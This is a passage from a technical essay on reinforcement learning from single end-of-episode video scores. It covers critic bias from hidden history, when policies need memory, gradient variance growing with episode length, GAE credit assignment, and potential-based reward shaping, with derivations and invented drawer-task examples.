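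Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, proved convergence to the same kind of limit and bounded its distance from the values $\hat Q$ that a learner with the full history would find. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, measured as total variation distance, between two predictions of the next observation: one from the agent's state and action, the other from the entire history. With rewards between 0 and 1,

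$$|Q^* - \hat Q| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The guarantee is strong only if the state leaves out almost nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no value can exceed 100, while the bound is 10,000 times $\varepsilon$, so it is informative only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.01. The bound can be applied to the drawer by treating the final score as part of the last observation. Given only the state, scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely, but the history determines the score. That makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.5, so the bound rules out no possible error.

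### Where RoboCLIP stands

Sontakke and colleagues trained RoboCLIP's agents with PPO, which usually combines actual returns with bootstrapping. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, with no bootstrapping at $\lambda = 1$. The arm that opens the drawer at step 40 of 128 does so 88 steps before the final reward. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, that reward's direct weight on the action is only $0.95^{88}$, or about 1%, of its weight in a full return. The rest of the signal has to pass through the critic's predictions, so PPO is much closer here to a bootstrapped method than to one that uses the final score directly.

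RoboCLIP's policy acts on the simulator's state, while the reward depends on the video. The state describes the present more precisely than the video does, but it doesn't record the past. An agent that reached a cabinet handle with a wide circular swing may end in the same state as one that moved straight to it, yet receive a different score. The paper's formal notation obscures this by defining the reward at each step as a function of the current observation and action.

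The results suggest this did limited damage in RoboCLIP's experiments. In tasks such as closing a drawer, the final state already separates success from failure, so a state-only critic can predict much of the score. The final state would no longer be enough if the instruction were to open the drawer and then close it.

Relying more on actual returns has helped in problems where the agent can't observe the full state. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reviews earlier work and reports that Q-learning often does poorly in these problems, while sarsa($\lambda$), which is oriented more towards total reward, often does very well.

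### Old data brings old histories

Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly, so they need less interaction with the environment. Sontakke and colleagues note that RoboCLIP's reward can also be used with such algorithms. This is technically possible, but the buffer contains histories that the current policy would no longer produce.

An invented example shows the effect. Half the episodes in a buffer come from an early policy that opens and shuts the drawer in 10% of its episodes and never touches it in the rest. The other half come from a later policy that completes the task 90% of the time. The policies also differ in a habit that has no effect on the score: at step 110, the early one twitches the gripper 80% of the time and the later one 20%. A critic trained on the whole buffer learns these averages:

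| Action at step 110 | Share of episodes from the early policy | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch the gripper | 80% | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 |
| Keep still | 20% | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 |

The critic rates keeping still almost three times as highly as twitching, although neither action changes anything. It has learned which policy tended to produce which action. Data from either policy alone wouldn't cause this error, because a policy without memory twitches equally often after a success and after a failure.

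Han and colleagues derive this *off-policy bias* in general form. At the last step, the critic's value for an action includes the average contribution of everything that came before it, with weights that depend on how often each past policy chose that action. An algorithm like PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, largely avoids this bias but can still have fixed-point bias.

Both biases come from what the critic receives. Han and colleagues therefore define its value over the current state and action together with all earlier steps of the interval, and they leave the policy without memory of those steps. They proved that this critic has a single fixed point, the correct value, for any data that covers all the possible histories. In practice, they split the value into two parts,

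$$Q(\text{history}, s, a) = H(\text{history}) + C(s, a)$$

so that $H$ can account for what the agent has already achieved and only $C$ affects the choice of action.

They tested this on simulated locomotion and reaching tasks with one reward every 15 to 20 steps. The method outperformed standard soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm. With a reward every 20 steps, it came close to soft actor-critic trained on a reward at every step. These intervals are much shorter than RoboCLIP's 128 steps, and in the main experiments the delayed reward was the sum of ordinary per-step rewards. A video score is harder to predict, and the critic might need much of the same footage as the scorer.

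Kar and colleagues also give a version of their gradient theorem with a critic, but they point to a general obstacle. The critic takes the whole history as input, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. There is no known efficient way to estimate this critic.

### When does the policy itself need memory?

Even a perfect gradient estimate only improves the policy within the class the designer chose. If that class contains no good policy, the agent can't learn one.

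In the drawer task, the drawer is shut and the arm is at rest both at the beginning and after a success. A deterministic policy that receives only the state and starts pulling at step 0 will therefore pull again at step 105 and reopen the drawer.

Adding the step number solves most of this. The policy can pull if the drawer is shut before step 80, push if it's open after step 80, and otherwise rest. It doesn't need to remember opening the drawer, because a drawer that is shut after step 80 has probably already been opened and closed. Memory would help only when something goes wrong. For example, if the gripper keeps slipping until step 80, the policy will rest beside a drawer it never opened, even though there may still be time to finish the task.

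Suppose the instruction is instead "look inside the drawer, then leave it as you found it", and the drawer starts open or shut at random. Either way, it is open after the inspection. The right action then depends on how the episode began, and no schedule can supply that information, so a policy without memory will be right at most half the time.

Han and colleagues use an abstract version of this problem to prove that an agent needs memory to maximize some delayed rewards. An episode starts at random in one of two states, and the only action in either state leads to the same middle state. The agent then chooses between two actions, and the starting state determines which one earns the reward. A policy that remembers the starting state always earns 1, while a policy without memory averages 0.5.

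They also define a condition, *past-invariance*, under which memory is usually unnecessary. Let $h$ and $k$ be any two possible pasts of equal length, and $x$ and $y$ any two continuations, also of equal length, that can follow either past. Write $R(h, x)$ for the reward the agent gets when $x$ follows $h$. The condition is

$$R(h, x) > R(h, y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad R(k, x) > R(k, y)$$

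A reward is past-invariant if the past can change how much reward the agent gets but not which continuation is better. A sum of per-step rewards always meets this condition, but a reward for "open the drawer, then close it" does not. With 40 steps left, opening and closing the drawer is better than resting if the arm has never touched it, but not if the task is already complete. Han and colleagues give a counterexample in which the best policy needs memory even though the reward is past-invariant, and their method searches only among policies that receive the state and the position within the interval.

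Bacchus and colleagues write that, in the general case, a policy has to map histories to actions. They also proved that when the relevant past is added to the state as a label, an optimal policy for the labelled problem is also optimal for the original one. Their algorithm constructs the labels from rewards written as logical formulas about the past.

The number of labels needed for each original state depends on the formula. One bit is enough to record whether the drawer has ever been open, but a reward for the drawer having been open exactly $n$ steps ago can need $2^n$ labels, because the agent has to keep track of whether the drawer was open at each step in between. For $n = 16$, that is 65,536 labels.

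In principle, an agent can always handle a history-dependent reward by keeping the complete history. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses this approach to prove a formal equivalence between Markovian and non-Markovian decision processes. But an agent that treats every history as a separate state will hardly ever encounter the same one twice, so it has almost no repeated visits to average over. Reward machines and recurrent policies instead carry forward a summary from step to step, meant to keep only the parts of the history that matter.

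*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Following a correct gradient may therefore lead to a policy worse than the best memoryless one.

### When the camera hides part of the state

History can matter even if the task is Markovian. For the instruction "have the key in the drawer and the drawer shut", the true state determines whether the agent has succeeded, because it includes the key's position. But once the drawer is shut, a camera records the same image whether the key is inside or has fallen behind the cabinet, so only earlier frames can show which happened.

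In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) present a model that computes a reward from two camera views of the current moment and a sentence describing the goal. They acknowledge a theoretical limitation, which is that the model isn't Markovian with respect to the true state because images show only part of that state. It may give the same reward to different states whose images are identical because something relevant is out of view.

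If the cameras are fixed, the state determines the images, so a score computed from the current images is still a function of the state. It is the wrong function, because the images don't distinguish the two positions of the key. The score starts to depend on history when a designer corrects this error by giving the scorer earlier frames. Two episodes can then end in the same true state but receive different scores, for example if the arm blocks the camera's view of the key dropping in only one of them.

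Krack and colleagues say that memory, or access to the full trajectory, can make such a reward theoretically sound. The reward is then Markovian with respect to the *belief state*, a probability distribution over possible true states given everything observed so far. An agent that learns from the simulator's current state, as in RoboCLIP, doesn't receive the belief state as input.

The limitation also affects how they use their model. They add its output to a success signal through potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score and leaves the best policy unchanged if the score depends only on the state. They conclude that this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their images.

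Krack and colleagues found that the model ranked more than 80% of pairs of moments correctly when the true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalized scale, but that its accuracy fell for larger differences. They attribute this to moments that look alike but have very different rewards, such as those just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. In their simulated tasks, though, two cameras usually show the whole scene, and PPO agents trained with the shaped reward learned most of the eight tasks.

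## Why is one score at the end hard to learn from?

Adding a record of the past to the agent's state can remove the critic errors caused by hidden history, but the agent still receives no reward for 127 steps and then one score for all 128 actions. The same problem would arise if the score depended only on the final frame.

### One number multiplies every action

Write $H$ for the number of steps in an episode and $b$ for a baseline, such as the average score of recent episodes. The gradient estimate from one episode is

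$$\hat g = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If an episode scores 0.8 and the average is 0.5, training makes all 128 of its actions more likely, each with the same weight of 0.3. This includes the pull that opened the drawer, the push that shut it and any idle movement in between. Selvakumar (2026) points out in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* that using the average score of other attempts at the same task as the baseline reduces the noise but still gives every action in an episode the same advantage.

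The agent can still learn, but it needs many episodes. Across them, the twitch occurs about equally often in good and bad runs, so its adjustments cancel, while the pull occurs more often in good runs.

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, the algorithm can multiply each $u_t$ by only the rewards that came after it, because an action can't affect earlier rewards. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of this estimator doesn't depend on episode length, while the variance of the basic estimator grows polynomially with it. With a single final reward, the two estimators are identical, because the entire reward comes after every action.

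### How the noise grows with episode length

The probabilities of the available actions sum to 1 in every state, so $u_t$ averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

For two different steps, the product of their terms also averages to zero, because the earlier term is already settled when the agent makes the later choice. Only the squares remain. If the average squared length of each $u_t$ is at most $C$, and the score and baseline lie between 0 and 1, then

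$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 \le \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u_t \rVert^2 \le CH$$

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove that the variance is at most proportional to the episode length for any end-of-episode reward between 0 and 1. They note that the standard bounds for rewards that accumulate over the episode grow with the cube of the length, because the total reward can grow too.

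*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that the variance itself, not just an upper bound on it, grows almost linearly when the return has little correlation with any individual action.

In an invented example, a policy picks one of two options with equal probability at each of 128 steps, and a separate parameter controls each choice. The score is 1 if the choice at step 40 is right and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 0.5. The gradient estimate for the parameter at step 40 is then +0.25 in every episode, while the estimate for each of the other 127 parameters is +0.25 or −0.25 at random. The squared length of the noise is therefore 127 times that of the signal, and would be 255 times if the episode were twice as long.

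Averaging over a batch of $B$ episodes divides the noise by $B$. Wei and colleagues approximate the expected cosine between an unbiased batch estimate and the true gradient as $1/\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}$, where $\nu$ is the ratio of noise to signal. With $\nu = 127$, a batch of 16 episodes gives a cosine of about 0.33, so an update from a batch that small mostly moves the policy in irrelevant directions. The cosine rises to 0.71 with 128 episodes and 0.94 with 1,024.

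Salimans and colleagues avoid this growth by using evolution strategies, which randomly change the policy's parameters once per episode and then keep them fixed until it ends. Each episode then has one random vector instead of 128 separate random actions, so the corresponding term in the variance doesn't depend on episode length. They recommend the method for long episodes in which actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates exist, conditions that apply to many tasks with whole-episode video rewards. But on most Atari games, it needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard actor-critic method to reach the same performance. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language-model agents, but cautions that the total variance of evolution strategies may still depend on episode length.

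### How much of the score reaches the first action?

RoboCLIP's learning algorithm, PPO, usually reduces the noise with a critic and *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested. It starts from the one-step error of the critic,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

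which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic predicted. The advantage of an action is a weighted sum of this error and all later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The estimate uses only the immediate error when $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. Values in between balance noise against errors in the critic.

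Suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere at the start of training. Every $\delta$ is zero except the last, which equals the final score $R$, so an action $n$ steps before the end has an advantage of $(\gamma\lambda)^n R$. The table gives the weights $(\gamma\lambda)^n$ for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, next to the weights from discounting alone.

| Action | Steps before the end | Discounting alone | GAE with an untrained critic |
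|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 127 | 0.28 | 0.0004 |
| Opening the drawer | 88 | 0.41 | 0.0045 |
| Shutting the drawer | 28 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Last action | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last action gets about 2,400 times as much weight as the first. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, but multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. Removing the discount doesn't help much, since the first action would still get only $0.95^{127} \approx 0.0015$ times the weight of the last. Schulman and colleagues describe GAE as ignoring errors much more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead, which is about 17 steps here. Even the push that shuts the drawer comes more than 17 steps before the score.

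A good critic removes most of the problem. Suppose it has learned that opening the drawer raises the expected final score from 0.2 to 0.6. The value then jumps at step 40, and the one-step error is $0.4 \times 0.99^{88}$, or about 0.17. The advantage at that step includes this error at full weight, with no need to wait for the end of the episode. Schulman and colleagues note that choosing $\lambda$ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas discounting biases it even with a perfect critic if the goal is the undiscounted score. So GAE can work well with an end-of-episode reward, but only after the critic has learned to predict that reward from earlier states.

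### Moving the signal back one step at a time

How quickly the critic learns this depends on its training targets. One-step bootstrapping is slow because it updates each state's value by looking only one step ahead. If all values start at 0, the first scored episode changes only the value of the last state before the reward. The second episode changes the value of the state before that, because its successor now has a nonzero value. If the agent repeats the same 128 states and updates them in order, the signal takes 128 episodes to reach the first state.

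That assumes each update replaces the old value completely. If each update moves the value only a tenth of the way to its target, the first state takes about 1,280 episodes to reach half its correct value (without discounting). Real agents rarely return to exactly the same state, so a neural network has to generalize between similar ones.

Longer delays slowed learning in experiments in *RUDDER* (2018), which introduced a method for redistributing delayed rewards. Raising the delay from 10 to 40 increased learning time about sevenfold for Q-learning and about fivefold for a Monte Carlo method, which learns from complete returns. At a delay of 40, Q-learning took about eight times as long as the Monte Carlo method.

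A designer can also train the critic on complete returns and use GAE only for the policy. From the first episode onwards, the target for every state is then the discounted final score. Schulman and colleagues did this and found no difference in performance from targets that mix in the critic's own predictions. The final score no longer has to spread back through the critic's predictions step by step, but each target is now the outcome of a single run, so it includes all the randomness in the run's later steps.

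### When is a critic worth having?

Wei and colleagues tested this trade-off on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run, with episodes of 5, 25 and 200 steps. They added up the ordinary per-step rewards, rescaled the total to between 0 and 1, and gave it to the agent only at the final step.

They compared PPO with a critic-free method that, like SRPO, compares episodes within a group. PPO's $\lambda$ varied with episode length. In long episodes, the actual return had a weight at the first step of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51, depending on the setting. (The usual $\lambda = 0.95$ gives 0.0015 over 128 steps, towards the low end of this range.)

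Longer episodes made the critic more useful. On the pendulum task with 5-step episodes, the critic-free method beat the version of PPO that relied least on its critic, and did so at every batch size tested, from 4 episodes up. With 25 steps it needed about 1,000 episodes per batch to beat that version, and with 200 steps it matched it at 65,536 but never beat it. On the cheetah task, the critic-free method was better from 16 episodes per batch up when episodes had 5 steps, but it never matched PPO at 25 or 200 steps.

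These results favour using a critic lightly for long robot episodes, since no physical robot can collect tens of thousands of episodes per update. But the critics in this experiment received information that the policy didn't, and the final reward was a sum of ordinary rewards, not a video score.

### Success signals and graded scores

An agent that receives 1 for success and 0 otherwise learns nothing about the task before its first success. In a critic-free method that compares episodes within a group, identical scores produce zero advantage for every action. With a success rate of 0.1%, about 98.4% of groups of 16 episodes contain no success and therefore provide no training signal.

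Learning from one final score quickly gets harder as a task requires more stages to succeed. *h1* (2025) shows that when every stage must succeed and success is rare, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of episodes times the probability of complete success. If each stage succeeds half the time, the agent completes a five-stage task in 3.1% of episodes and a ten-stage task in 0.1%, so it needs 32 times as many episodes on the longer task to reach the same ratio.

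*The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes finding a good action from recognizing that it is good. With one reward at the end, trying a good action in a given state takes a polynomial number of samples, but estimating its advantage takes a number that grows exponentially with the remaining steps. This is probably because a correct early action barely changes the score while the agent keeps failing later on.

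With similarity scores, the gradient is nonzero from the first batch, because two different recordings almost never have exactly the same similarity to a sentence. But the differences in score may not reflect the task. In an invented example, none of the first episodes touches the drawer, and their scores vary around 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02 because of the arm's posture and the lighting. Reaching towards the handle adds 0.005. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take 128 episodes that reach for the handle and 128 that don't, while a difference of 0.05 would take only two of each.

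Multiplying the scores by 100 enlarges the noise as much as the signal. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group, as SRPO does, also makes trivial differences count as much as large ones. For example, the scores 0.210, 0.211, 0.212, 0.213 and 0.214 produce exactly the same advantages as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Wei and colleagues point out that standard deviations can differ between groups by orders of magnitude when rewards are continuous, and that dividing by them can give too much weight to uninformative groups. They left the division out of their main control experiments.

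Zhang and colleagues describe the scores of pretrained models used without further training as a semantic prior that isn't calibrated as a reward. These scores often have to be normalized, thresholded or differenced before they are usable. But a threshold turns the similarity score back into a success signal, and an agent whose scores never cross the threshold receives no information.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes having people sort whole episodes into several categories, which is easier than assigning exact numbers and gives more information than a yes or no. As with RoboReward's five grades, small irrelevant differences usually don't change the result, while near misses can still earn more than complete failures. But if every early episode falls into the lowest category, the agent is no better off than with a binary signal.

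### What theory guarantees when the score is a sum

Most theory about learning from one number per episode assumes that the number is a sum of hidden per-step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that knows which states and actions occurred in each episode but observes only the total reward. Each episode gives one linear equation in the per-step rewards. If an episode with steps A and B scores 0.5, one with A and C scores 0.7, and one with B and C scores 0.6, then A must be worth 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.4. When the totals are noisy, the learner estimates these values with least squares.

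They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds are

$$SAH\sqrt{K} \quad \text{(known dynamics)}, \qquad S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K} \quad \text{(unknown dynamics)}$$

where the second bound assumes $SA \ge H$. Regret that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ means that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. With a reward at every step, the best possible rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so even the first bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, or 20 for 100 states and 4 actions. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether this gap is necessary.

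The algorithm that gives the first bound is also computationally hard to run. The second algorithm is practical for small problems, but it deliberately explores state-action pairs it has rarely visited. Efroni and colleagues warn that a plain policy gradient may need a number of episodes exponential in $H$ when exploration is difficult.

More recent work covers large state spaces and fixed datasets. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that feedback on outcomes isn't inherently much harder to learn from than feedback on each step, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, quantify the added difficulty for fixed datasets. With per-step rewards between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$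 episodes, compared with a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when every reward is visible. The extra factor of $H$ would be 128 in the drawer episode. It appears even when the dynamics are deterministic and the data have good coverage, so it comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one number.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* for agents that collect their own data. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, multiplied by a measure of its models' complexity. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if a single distribution can cover the states and actions that every policy might visit. The algorithm's function classes must also be able to represent the true rewards, the true values and the results of Bellman updates. Under these conditions,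 the bound is within about a factor of $H$ of the bound for a comparable algorithm that observes every reward.

A score can still be hard to learn from when it is a sum of per-step rewards. The same paper constructs two-step problems with known dynamics in which a learner that observes each step's reward needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is the number of reward parameters, while a learner that observes only the total needs exponentially many in $d$.

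### When the score isn't a sum

A video score need not have this form. Sums are always past-invariant, and the reward for opening and then closing the drawer is not. Four scores show the conflict. At step 64 the drawer is shut and the arm at rest, whether the arm has already completed the task or never touched the drawer. It then either opens and shuts the drawer or rests. If the score is 1 whenever the drawer has been opened and then shut by the end, the results are:

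| | Opens and shuts the drawer | Rests |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer already opened and shut | 1 | 1 |
| Drawer never touched | 1 | 0 |

If each score were a sum of rewards $r_t(s,a)$, the two diagonals would have equal totals, because both contain the same two beginnings and the same two continuations. The totals here are 1 and 2, so no assignment of rewards to states and actions can reproduce these scores unless the state also records whether the drawer has been open.

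Ren and Xie show how much harder learning can become when the outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards. In their example, the outcome is the product of hidden 0-or-1 rewards, so an episode succeeds only if every step is right. Any learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even with deterministic dynamics and good coverage of individual states and actions. The problem is like opening a lock with $H$ two-way switches, where each failed attempt rules out only one combination, and 20 switches have about a million combinations. Every step is critical in this example, whereas the drawer task has only a few critical events. The result is therefore a reason for caution about long chains of requirements, but it doesn't imply that every video reward will fail.

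Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, prove that learning is possible without hidden per-step rewards if the score has a different kind of structure. The learner receives one binary label per episode, which is 1 with probability

$$\mu\big(w \cdot \phi(\tau)\big), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known vector of $d$ features of the whole episode and $w$ is an unknown vector of weights. The features may depend on the order of events, and the best policy may need to remember the past. Over $N$ episodes, the leading part of the regret bound is

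$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt{N}$$

Here $B$ limits the length of $w$, and $\kappa$, which can be as large as $e^B$, measures how flat the logistic curve can become.

A video encoder's vector could serve as $\phi(\tau)$, so this model is the closest of these to RoboCLIP. But the bound assumes finite sets of states and actions, and with 500 features its $d^3$ term alone is 125 million. Choosing the next policy may also be computationally intractable. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version, but it requires features that are sums over the steps and a way for the agent to explore all of them.

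One kind of video score does meet the requirement of a sum. If an encoder averages the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_H$ of the individual frames, the dot product with the goal is

$$z_d \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{z_d \cdot z_t}{H}$$

so each frame contributes its own reward, and a designer can pay these rewards step by step without changing the total. But averaging discards the order of events. An encoder that keeps it has to combine frames in some other way, and the guarantees for sums then no longer apply automatically.

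## Which ways of paying a score step by step keep the same goal?

A designer can use a score to reward an agent at each step instead of only at the end. Let $F_t$ be any score available after step $t$, whether it covers one frame, a window or the whole prefix, and let $F_0$ be the score before the first action. A *raw-score reward* gives the agent $F_t$ at every step, while a *difference reward* gives it the change, $F_t - F_{t-1}$. MineCLIP, a video reward model for Minecraft, has a raw-score version called DIRECT and a difference version called DELTA. The two rewards use the same scores but can lead an agent to opposite behaviour.

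### Raw scores reward waiting

Suppose the arm is holding the drawer almost shut, at a score of 0.8. The episode ends when the drawer is completely shut, which brings the score to 1, or after 100 steps. If the reward at each step is the raw score, an agent that holds the drawer where it is earns $100 \times 0.8 = 80$, while an agent that shuts it on the twelfth step earns $11 \times 0.8 + 1 = 9.8$.

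With $\gamma = 0.99$ the totals are about 50.7 and 9.3, so the agent still does better by waiting. Finishing now earns 1, and finishing one step later earns $0.8 + \gamma$, which is more for any $\gamma$ above 0.2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed termination.

The incentive to wait disappears if every episode runs for 100 steps, because an agent that finishes on step 12 collects 1 at each remaining step and earns 97.8 in total. But maximizing the sum of the scores is still a different goal from maximizing the final score. An agent that stays at 0.9 throughout earns 90, more than the 75 earned by one that spends 50 steps at 0.5 and then 50 at 1, even though the second agent has the higher final score.

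Difference rewards reverse the preference in the drawer example. Holding the drawer earns 0 and shutting it earns 0.2.

Rewarding each increase in the score keeps the same goal only if the reward also penalizes decreases. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point.

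Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using two small grid worlds where an agent has to find the single gap in a line of wall or lava. When they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and ignored moves away from it, none of 20 runs learned the task. When the reward used the same distances but also counted moves away, 17 of 20 runs reached a success rate of at least 10%.

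### What the changes add up to

Without discounting, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (F_t - F_{t-1}) = F_T - F_0$$

The agent can't affect $F_0$, so maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the final score.

With discounting, the plus and minus terms have different weights and no longer cancel. Multiplying the newer score by $\gamma$ corrects this:

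$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(\gamma F_t - F_{t-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} F_t - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} F_t = \gamma^T F_T - F_0$$

A plain difference is larger than this corrected one by $(1-\gamma)F_t$. A designer who discounts but pays plain differences therefore gets

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(F_t - F_{t-1}) = \gamma^T F_T - F_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F_t$$

The last term is a small raw-score reward. At a score of 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.99$ it is only 0.008 per step, but it can still change which behaviour is best. For example, consider two invented 100-step episodes that start at a score of 0. In one, the score climbs evenly to 0.8 in the first 10 steps and then stalls, while in the other it climbs evenly to 1 over the whole episode.

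| Total reward | Fast, stalls at 0.8 | Slow, reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences, no discounting | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Plain differences, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Corrected differences, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The stalled episode scores higher only in the middle row. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* of a "semantic trap", in which an agent pursues high rewards from intermediate steps and neglects the task. They avoid it with a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

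The sums also telescope only if the rewards are differences of a single score. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the progress between two frames, and rewards the agent with the prediction for each adjacent pair plus a success signal. These predictions are not guaranteed to cancel. If the network gave +0.30 for opening a drawer and −0.28 for shutting it, an agent could gain 0.02 per cycle by repeatedly opening and shutting it. Training on pairs in both orders pushes the predictions towards cancelling, and any remaining error did little visible harm in the paper's experiments, where agents came close to perfect success on nine of ten Metaworld tasks after 200,000 interactions per task.

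### The shaping theorem

Often the designer already has a task reward, such as a success signal, and wants the score only as guidance. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of guidance is always safe. Let $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, be any function of the state, and replace the task reward $r$ with

$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

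where $s'$ is the next state. Every policy that is optimal for $r'$ is then also optimal for $r$, and vice versa.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal action values $Q^*$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

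This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the best action stays the best. As Klassen notes, the same shift applies to the values of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

The theorem's converse is that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that other forms can still be safe in particular environments, though none is safe in all of them.

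*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasizes that the potential doesn't have to be accurate. This is a large advantage for video scores, which are often wrong. If a score used as a potential gives 0.9 to a robot holding the wrong object, it can slow learning, but it can't make holding the wrong object the goal.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a video-based estimate of task progress this way in *Event2Reward*. They trained the estimator partly on recordings in which a robot stalls, drops something or recovers, and added the corrected differences between its estimates to the task reward. Across 40 simulated tasks, agents trained with this combined reward succeeded 18 percentage points more often than agents trained on the task reward alone. On three precise insertion tasks with a real robot, 30 minutes of training brought the success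 rate to 60.0%, 36.7 points above the same baseline.

### What happens to the last score

In an episode that ends, shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The agent's actions can affect only the first term. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how that term can change which of two final states an agent prefers. One state gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

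Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at the state where an episode ends, even if the episode ends because it runs out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Shaping then adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every return, whatever the agent does.

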